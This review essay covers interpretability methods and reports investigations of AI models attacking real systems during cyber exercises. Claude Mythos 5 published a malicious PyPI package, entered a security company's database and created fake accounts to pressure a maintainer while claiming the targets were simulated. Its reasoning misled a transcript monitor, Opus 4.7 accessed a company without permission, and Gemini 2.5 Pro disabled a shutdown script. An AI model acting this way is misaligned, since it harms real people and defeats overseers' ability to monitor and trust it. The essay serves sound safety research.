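Researchers can compare a probe's AUROC with 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. A written description of an activation has no such baseline, because nobody can list all the wrong descriptions. A single sentence can also contain the right topic, an invented quotation and a claim about motive that nobody can check.

As a baseline for reconstruction, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses the average similarity between reconstructions and mismatched activations. Slava Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, tested whether a description could be matched to its activation among 1,000 candidates. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the match was correct 95.7% of the time, against 0.1% by chance. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to description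 and back works, not that the descriptions are good. Linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Šekrst and Geld make the general argument that a description can score well on reconstruction by identifying an activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right region. The second part could then be false without lowering the score, or could improve the score just because its wording points to the same region.

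*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one from Claude's ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. An LLM grader then checked the NLAs' claims against the text.

| Starting summaries | Final FVE | Claims judged true at the start | Claims judged true at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
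| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well, even though its summaries were nearly all wrong. One likely reason is that they usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few true words may account for most of the score.

The same researchers also added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary, and training removed the sentence within 100 steps. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove text that doesn't help the reconstruction. This gives some protection against irrelevant claims, but little against false claims that improve the reconstruction.

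These NLAs were small and had little training data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, with 64% of its claims about a text's theme judged true, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE, so the two copies were probably not communicating in a private code. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The team therefore reads descriptions for repeated themes, which it treats as hypotheses to check against other evidence.

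These accuracy checks all test claims about the text the model was reading. Šekrst and Geld point out that the checks don't cover claims about the model's reasoning, which are the main reason to use an NLA. The advice to seek other evidence is also hardest to follow for hidden aims and unspoken suspicions, because other evidence of them is scarce.

### Giving the descriptions a question with a known answer

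Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, restore a baseline by testing what someone can work out from the descriptions. One test is to identify an essay writer's native language from nine options, so chance accuracy is one in nine. They asked Qwen3-8B this question in 32 wordings, giving it either the essay or NLA descriptions of its own activations on the essay. With almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from the descriptions. Its activations evidently held information that it did not use when asked about the essay directly.

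Another test comes closer to checking a mechanistic claim. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a misleading mark beside one option, and gets it wrong. A grader must tell from the NLA description whether the mark caused the error. The researchers know the answer because they also ran the question without the mark. Scores improved early in training, but after that neither more training nor any change in the method improved them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

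They also tried rewarding the verbaliser for true claims. Doing this briefly at the end of training made checkable claims substantially more accurate. Doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague, which is one way for an NLA to avoid false claims. For a notice about a Korean language event, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Loyola University in Chicago, while the NLA rewarded throughout training described an academic event involving "Korean language or cultural participation".

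Longer training even lowered scores on two tests while reconstruction kept improving. One test was about the methods the model used for mathematics problems, and the other was about when a text was written. An investigator who picked the NLA with the best reconstruction could therefore end up with a less useful one.

### Tools that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer a researcher's questions about another model's activations, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test. The question narrows the output, but the oracle can guess an answer from the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%. An oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that, in which case the researcher could learn as much by reading the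 text.

*Activation Oracles* (2025), the paper that introduced the tool, includes an informal test of whether the oracle can detect invented facts. Qwen3-8B had made three errors when describing a film. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of them were errors. Asking Qwen3-8B about its own accuracy worked about as well.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that some poor results came from the scoring. On yes-or-no questions about sycophancy, an oracle nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50%. The difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" still separated cases where the correct answer was "Yes" from those where it was "No", with an AUROC of 0.83.

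For free text, they sampled several answers and kept only those that agreed. On the secret-word test, an oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten samples had to agree, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the same kind of test. Scoring every candidate worked best when an investigator could list the possible answers. Without a list, the best measure was agreement over 20 samples, though agreement can't expose an error that the oracle makes every time.

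In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol gives a label for each prompt, but it mostly tracked whether the prompt looked like an exam question, and it rarely appeared on safety tests unless the prompt announced an evaluation. At predicting the symbol from activations recorded before it, the best activation oracle set-up had a median AUROC of 0.632 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.661 for the best probe and 0.717 for the best version of a method that translates activations into likely words. None was reliable on all four benchmarks, and the team did not test NLAs.

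### Behaviour that nobody planted

Auditing games may overstate how well these tools work. An aim or secret word planted in training shows up in the activations as content unrelated to the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that hadn't been planted.

They collected odd responses from open models to real prompts and edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. It worked from the transcript alone or with one of three tools.

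| Evidence available | AUROC on 1,294 predictions about Gemma |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, either for the first target model or for a second, and switching to GPT-5.5 as the predictor didn't change this. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the NLA lowered the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.654. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The NLA output stated the causal link for three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

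Some descriptions were misleading. Gemma once filled in a Twitch channel name, "xqc", by copying a default setting from an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs add as a source of hypotheses. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each of four behaviours that the NLA paper had explained, including the replies in Russian. In every case, the models named the published cause within three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Someone would still have to find out which guess is right. The researchers also accept that NLAs can be useful for scanning many transcripts for something unusual.

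The test by Karvonen and colleagues covers only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain, where a researcher could make the edit instead of using the tools. Investigators need the tools most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a suspicion the model never stated changed what it did. The team regards failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones.

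## An agent that attacked real systems: the investigation of Claude Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems while repeatedly writing that they were part of a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers this attack and three other incidents involving Claude models. To investigate whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote, the researchers applied several methods to one transcript of about 1,880 actions.

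The attack happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the real internet reachable. Mythos 5 read that someone on the practice network regularly installed a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. At around action 67 it decided to publish a malicious package under that name, and it did so at around action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

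In its July disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic accepted what the model had written and attributed the attacks to the model's belief that the targets were part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated this explanation. In September Anthropic withdrew the conclusion, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

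Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed that it was in a simulation, even if it reasoned badly. It may have known or suspected that the internet was real but written that it was simulated. Or it may not have cared which was true.

### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

The written reasoning contains some doubt. At action 81, the model wrote in response to PyPI's bot protection that this "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, then decided that it was probably in a simulation after all. When security scanners later installed its package, the model described them as scripted parts of the exercise.

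The team tested whether the evidence was ambiguous by showing each tool output (the text a command returned) to separate instances of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original reasoning, the model clearly read new evidence as a sign of a real system only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether the system was real 27% of the time.

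The 79% and the 1% come from different tasks, since the separate instances had to answer the question and the original model could ignore it. But when the original model took a position, it chose the simulation more than 98% of the time.

The original model also had good reason to doubt at first that it was on the real internet, since its prompt said there was no internet access. Suppose this justified odds of 1,000 to 1 against the real internet, and each output was twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. Ten independent outputs would then bring the odds to about even (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the model saw hundreds. The outputs were not independent, because one very thorough simulation could have produced many of them. Still, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet, which Anthropic considered negligent.

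The team also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package.

It then jumped to about 40% after a context compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a summary so that a long run can continue. It had fallen after an earlier compaction. The model's answers therefore seem to have depended partly on how the text in its context described its earlier work.

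The model's answers also depended on who would apparently read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was presented as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the team asked why it was continuing, 56% of the time it reverted to saying it was certain the environment was a simulation. It stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to at most 2%, without any new evidence.

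Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. But a model with no settled belief could also contradict itself, so the contradictions don't prove that the model was hiding a belief.

### Changing the evidence

The team next used resampling, which here meant editing the transcript before a chosen action and replaying it from that point. At action 67, the team added cues that the internet was real, such as details of genuine security certificates. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still took actions outside the practice network in about 45% of continuations, with or without the cues.

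The realism cues may have changed the model's wording more than its belief, so it doesn't follow that the model didn't care whether the target was real. The team combined replays from actions 58 and 67 and asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 17% of answers with the cues and 10% without them, and the error bars were wide and overlapped. These answers suggest that the cues had little or no effect on what the model believed, although its reasoning suggested a large effect.

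The model's behaviour did change after a blunter edit, in which the team added a line stating that the server was live on the public internet and not a copy. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. This is evidence against complete indifference, because the model treated real and simulated targets differently once the text left no doubt that the server was real. It doesn't show that the earlier statements were sincere, since a model looking for an excuse would also have to stop when the excuse no longer worked.

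The model may have persisted partly for reasons that had little to do with its beliefs about the internet. When the team inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next action, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also influenced how the model interpreted new evidence.

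Training may also have contributed, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations and the model could have learned to assume it was in one whenever it was unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the environment was simulated, which was true in those cases. The researchers found no single root cause. But a version trained with more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

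Resampling produced a clearer result for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in another of the incidents. The model wrote that the company was real but assumed the exercise's organisers had permission to include it. The team tested these two ideas separately.

| Text added to the transcript | Opus 4.7 continued to access the company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing an established business | 67% |
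| Banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The attack evidently depended on the assumption of permission, not on whether the company was real. With the banner in place, most of the remaining access was limited to reading pages or data. The experiment worked well because the researchers could change what the text said about permission without changing what it said about the company. With Mythos 5, the stated belief and the one it may have hidden were about the same fact, so any edit relevant to one was also relevant to the other.

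### Looking inside the model

Evidence from inside a model could in principle reveal a belief that differs from the one it states. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, and a simpler tool, the template lens (T-lens). To build a template for a word such as "perhaps", the T-lens averages the activations just before that word in a collection of texts. It then measures how closely a new activation resembles the template. A close resemblance suggests that the model represents something related to "perhaps", even if it writes another word.

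The team looked at sentences in which Mythos 5 said without hedging that its environment was simulated. Templates for uncertainty words were elevated at 11.6% of token positions in these sentences, compared with 8.2% in a matched control, so most of the signal was also present in the control. The T-lens also can't show what the uncertainty was about. A model might be quite sure that it is in a simulation and still doubt that its next command will work.

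The NLA results address the question more directly. The model explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the NLA descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real. The team excluded cases where the nearby text mentioned that possibility. In one example, the model wrote that it was on a simulated checkout page from the payment company Stripe, while the NLA description referred to a real Stripe page.

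The word "real" here could mean that the page was on the live internet, or only that a working Stripe page had loaded instead of an error message. NLAs also often get details wrong. To interpret the 19%, we would need to know how often the same NLA produces "real" when the model is in a simulation and has no reason to doubt that it is in one.

The third result concerns 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. The researchers ran the NLA five times on each answer and counted the answers for which at least three runs showed signs of rationalisation at ten or more tokens. They found 103 (4%). Some of the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "building a justification for continuing".

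Anthropic also gives an innocent explanation. In these answers the model was arguing that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task afterwards. The NLA may have described the text without detecting a hidden motive.

A comparison using another model doesn't rule this out. The team found similar signals in 10 of 210 answers in which an internal research model carried on with its task, but no reliable signal in answers where it admitted that the targets were real and stopped. When the model stopped, it didn't need to justify continuing, so the innocent explanation predicts the same difference. A better control would be a model that is in a simulation and correctly explains why it may continue. If the NLA described that as rationalisation just as often, the signal would be little evidence of motive.

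### Why the text still counted for more

Anthropic said the internal results were inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model had unstated doubts. It said it trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Results from resampling and internal tools depend more on how researchers set up the experiment and leave more room for interpretation.

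In September the researchers mostly didn't take the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers at face value, so this ranking is less odd than it seems after the mistake in July. Taken at face value, such text is useful only if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly. The researchers instead compared what the model wrote under different conditions, such as when they showed it the same outputs in isolation or told it that its answer was private. These comparisons show that its statements were unreliable without requiring any of them to be true, but they can't show what an accurate statement would have been.

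Most of the comparisons also relied on LLM graders. The researchers trusted differences between conditions scored by the same grader more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions.

The model's written reasoning also misled an automated monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. In Anthropic's test, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, it flagged about 50%.

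### A second incident

Mythos 5 also attacked real people in July 2026, during a separate exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* identified no resulting harm, but said AISI could not yet tell how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

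Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started from a compaction summary written just before the model submitted the code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" and added up to 16 clarifications indicating in different ways that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its commands, or asked it a direct question.

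After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, if preparations are counted. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The same gap between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models in the main comparison when the question was whether an attack would harm a real person, but only three showed it clearly when the question was whether the maintainer was real. A researcher's conclusion about half of those six models would therefore depend on which question they used to measure belief, even though the two seem almost equivalent.

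Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers have such a file. In 12%, it cited dates in 2026, although the year was 2026.

The team considers this evidence of motivated reasoning, partly because every invalid argument supported continuing the attack. That pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and arguments for the correct conclusion were therefore more likely to be valid. A stronger reason is that Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The team's evidence came from the models' behaviour, reasoning and answers, not from measurements of activations.

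Anthropic published its own analysis of these runs, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. It reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, citing overreach and dishonesty. The fake accounts were plainly deceptive, but they don't show whether the model thought it was deceiving a person or a character in an exercise.

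Both organisations have arranged for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, and Järviniemi and colleagues said that AISI was sharing its transcripts too. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents. An October METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's August report and did not investigate these transcripts.

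Anthropic also published the PyPI transcript, so anyone can check the interpretation of the text, but repeating the internal measurements requires access to the model.

### What a decisive internal test would need

Researchers would first need a definition of belief that they could test. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. It might work to define a belief as an internal state that changes with evidence about whether the environment is real and that affects what the model does. The three explanations of the PyPI attack would then lead to different predictions.

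| Explanation | State while the model writes "simulated" | Effect of pushing the state towards "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief in a simulation | Simulated | Attack stops |
| Hidden knowledge that the internet was real | Real | Little change |
| Indifference | Either | Little change |

The T-lens and the NLA give weak evidence for the middle column and none for the last. Both columns are needed because a model that represents the internet as real might be concealing this or might not care.

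To fill in the middle column, researchers need a method for reading the model's internal state, and they need to have tested it on cases where that state is known. Knowing whether an environment is real doesn't tell them what the model believes, because the model may be mistaken. They could train models to hold a particular belief and conceal it, as in an auditing game, and check whether the method recovers the belief. They would also have to show that the method doesn't merely respond to the topic of simulations. Even then, a planted belief might be easier to find than one the model formed without such training.

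For the last column, they would steer the state at action 67 while leaving the transcript unchanged, and compare the result with steering of the same strength in random directions. They would need about 190 runs with each kind of steering to detect a fall in the attack rate from 45% to 35% at two standard errors.

A convincing test of steering would also have to change the model's action even when its written reasoning stays the same. Steering might make the model write "this is real", and that sentence could stop the attack by itself. In the incident with the internal research model, when the team began the model's reasoning with a statement that its situation was real, the share of replays in which it backed down within ten actions rose from 5.5% to 100%.

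Researchers can't safely run such a test on the live internet, and in a replica the model would be right to think it was in a simulation. In Anthropic's replicas of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and each time it had treated the environment or the people in it as fake. Researchers could avoid some of this problem by stopping at the first action after the intervention, because everything the model had read by then would come from the real incident. But the result would apply only to that point in the transcript. The model's answers about real-world harm changed so much between action 67 and the upload at around action 1,400 that its belief, if it had one, may have changed too.

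## The dispute over what the early successes showed

In December 2025, before Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that its main aim was no longer near-complete reverse engineering, which means recovering the whole algorithm a network runs. The team is one of the leading groups in mechanistic interpretability, and Nanda had led the study of modular addition, one of the best examples of that aim.

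The team now treats full reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and judges methods by how well they do on proxy tasks. A proxy task is a practical test on current models that stands in for a safety goal nobody can test yet. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, the proxy task might be to stop a current model from doing so.

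### Why the team changed its plan

The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress on full reverse engineering. It found that most techniques struggled with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. Its list of obstacles includes sampling, multi-turn conversations and tool calls, all of which make output more open-ended. But open-ended output was only part of the team's case. The list also includes self-repair, where other parts of a model compensate for a disabled one, as the backup heads did when GPT-2 chose between two names.

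Another group's success also influenced the team. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nobody had to understand in detail how the model recognised a test. However, the result is hard to verify, because subtracting the vector might have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it.

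In some cases, the DeepMind team didn't need internal tools. For example, it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The chain of thought suggested a conflict between finishing the task and allowing the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

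The team had spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether the features these tools find could help detect harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The new prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) and requests that only looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capitals.

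An ordinary linear probe on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on those prompts, and probes that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. The researchers had expected probes that used only a few features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because such probes would have less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns.

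The autoencoders had also discarded useful information. When the team trained ordinary probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations, AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same across 113 datasets. They imagined a researcher who picks the best of five ordinary probing methods using validation data, and tested whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to the options would improve the test score. The researcher would have picked them on 14 datasets, but the average score fell slightly. Adding them also gave no average gain when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team recalls that early results often looked promising until they tried a stronger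 baseline.

All of these tests were yes-or-no classification tasks, so open-ended output can't explain the failures.

Sparse autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful prompts. Removing this cue probably helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison may understate the autoencoders' value. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

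Sam Marks, who worked on Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, replied that the probing tests don't show whether sparse autoencoders decompose activations well, because even a perfect decomposition might not make sparse probes generalise better. Marks thinks that when a simple baseline wins, this usually shows that the task needed interpretability less than people thought. Nanda answered that the team had also considered other failed applications and known defects, and that such a large gap suggested the features were not the right concepts.

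*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides more direct evidence of a defect, using artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Real activations may behave differently, but the result casts doubt on reconstruction scores, which the DeepMind team had relied on in early 2024.

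### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim a few days after the announcement, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). His best argument is that researchers can't tell when an alignment method will stop working on future models unless they know why it works. That knowledge may let them predict which changes would break it.

Gao expects this understanding to grow out of small cases. Researchers would learn from a fully interpretable GPT-1 how to make an interpretable GPT-2, and they might find structures that recur in larger models. Gao compares the GPT-2 name circuit with newer circuits from OpenAI. The name circuit's 26 heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But as Gao acknowledges, OpenAI trained its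 models from scratch to be easier to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show that existing models are as simple.

Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), points to practical benefits of interpretability research. For example, in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to explain image classifiers and used it to find a better one. This shows that early results were useful for building models, but not that they made models safe.

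A commenter on Gao's post objected that full understanding is unattainable, because certainty about any answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could make the answer wrong. Less certain arguments are more realistic, but self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer, both found in GPT-2 small, make even these difficult in practice.

### The charge that the new plan is too modest

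Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, criticised the DeepMind plan on different grounds in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them, so researchers who pursue only work with a foreseeable benefit within ten years may miss the most important discoveries. Ngo wants alignment research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance that a solution will work. He also worries that practical projects may mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

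Rohin Shah of the DeepMind team replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work. Shah thinks methods such as monitoring chains of thought could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure of this beforehand. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard alignment is and how much certainty it requires, and results about circuits or probes can't settle those questions.

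*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* makes the related criticism that pragmatic work may only make existing strategies more effective, while ambitious interpretability might one day guarantee that a model reports its beliefs honestly. This is a good reason to keep some researchers working on ambitious interpretability, but the criticism compares what pragmatic work does now with a guarantee that is still hypothetical.

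*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) raises another concern, that comparing every method with simple baselines rewards whatever improves a score, whether or not it adds understanding. The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example by asking researchers to predict which prompt change will stop an unwanted behaviour.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) suggests combining the two approaches. Researchers would train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, passing the information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. They could measure how accurate the predictions are, but might not gain much of the assistant's understanding themselves.

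### Explaining the whole agent

Some researchers think that both sides focus too narrowly on the model. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations of agents must cover whole trajectories and systems. Their best argument is that an early mistake may cause a failure only several steps later. For example, an agent may misread something at step 1, which limits its reasoning at step 3, affects its choice of tool at step 5 and causes a failure at step 8. A correct explanation of step 8 could still miss the misreading that caused the failure.

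They also criticise SHAP, a method that credits each component with the average amount it adds to every possible combination of the others. Suppose an agent succeeds only if perception, planning and tool use all work. A component then adds 1 if the other two are present and 0 otherwise, so each gets a score of 1/3. Every agent of this kind would get the same scores, so the scores can't show what went wrong in a particular run.

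This is a good argument against using SHAP on an agent's components, but it doesn't rule out other causal methods, such as resampling. Zhu and colleagues report no experiments of their own.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared explanations of classifiers with explanations of agents.

| | Classifiers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether a job advert is for an IT job | 50 airline service tasks and 33 web tasks |
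| System | Two small text classifiers | Agents running on o4-mini and GPT-4.1 |
| Explanation | The words that most influenced the answer | GPT-5's verdicts on six kinds of error |
| Test of the explanation | Does the ranking of words stay stable when the input changes slightly? | Are the errors more common in failed runs? |

The rankings were fairly stable for the simpler classifier, with a correlation of 0.86, and less so for the small neural network, at 0.61. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 labeled the agent as having lost track of the situation in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. These percentages fit 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. With 19 failures and 31 successes, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1.7% of the time. Since the team checked six kinds of error, this is only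 moderate evidence.

The results for the web tasks are even weaker, because only two runs succeeded. The paper emphasises that poor tool choices appeared only in failed runs. But GPT-5 found this error in 15 of the 33 runs, so two runs picked at random would both be free of it 29% of the time.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of open-ended output, because the task, the system, the explanation and the test all change together. Even among the classifiers, stability fell from 0.86 to 0.61 when only the model changed.

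Chaduvula and colleagues tried to connect the two halves by training a simple model to predict whether an airline run succeeded from GPT-5's six yes-or-no verdicts on it, then applying SHAP to that model. The resulting ranking of errors was plausible, but it explained the simple model, not the agent. Because GPT-5 had already reduced each trajectory to those verdicts, they never applied SHAP to the open-ended output itself.

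A better experiment would keep the model, the task and the explanation method the same and change only whether the model picks from a list or writes freely. The comparisons of steering vectors in multiple choice and free text came much closer to this.

### Three ways the early successes could mislead

People who say that the successes with classifiers make progress look greater than it is could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the results were wrong, that they were right but don't transfer to models with open-ended output, or that they were right but concern questions that matter little for alignment.

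To show that results were wrong, critics would need to find that the named parts don't cause the behaviour, or that a method fails on a network whose mechanism is already known. The criticism is fair for some popular tools, since some saliency maps failed the randomisation test and most of the sparse autoencoders failed on artificial data. But it doesn't apply to the best case studies, because the account of modular addition held up under ablations over every possible input, and several independent kinds of evidence support the curve detectors.

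To show that results don't transfer, critics would need a method that works on a model's closed-label output and fails on its open-ended output, with nothing else changed. Raj's hallucination vectors come close, since they worked on two-choice questions but not in free text at the same settings. But the Sonnet 4.5 vector changed what a model did in open-ended tests, and activation patching worked on an agent's decision to call a tool. Transfer therefore seems to depend on the method and the behaviour. The sparse autoencoder results don't help decide this, because those methods performed worse than simple probes even on closed-label tasks.

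To show that the results matter little for alignment, critics would need evidence that people with a correct mechanistic explanation make no better safety decisions than people without one. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between Nanda and sceptics of the field, gives a reason to expect this. One sceptic roughly estimated that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline that uses only word frequencies, could leave out everything that separates it from GPT-3.5. An explanation of 90% might then cover grammar and common facts but none of the abilities that make a model dangerous. Nanda replied that the important differences may lie in a few crucial places, which researchers could study without explaining everything else.

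Direct comparisons give this charge some support. Marks concedes that a simple search of the training data did well in the 2025 auditing game. Internal tools also did not improve the predictions of Karvonen and colleagues' predictor about the effects of editing a prompt.

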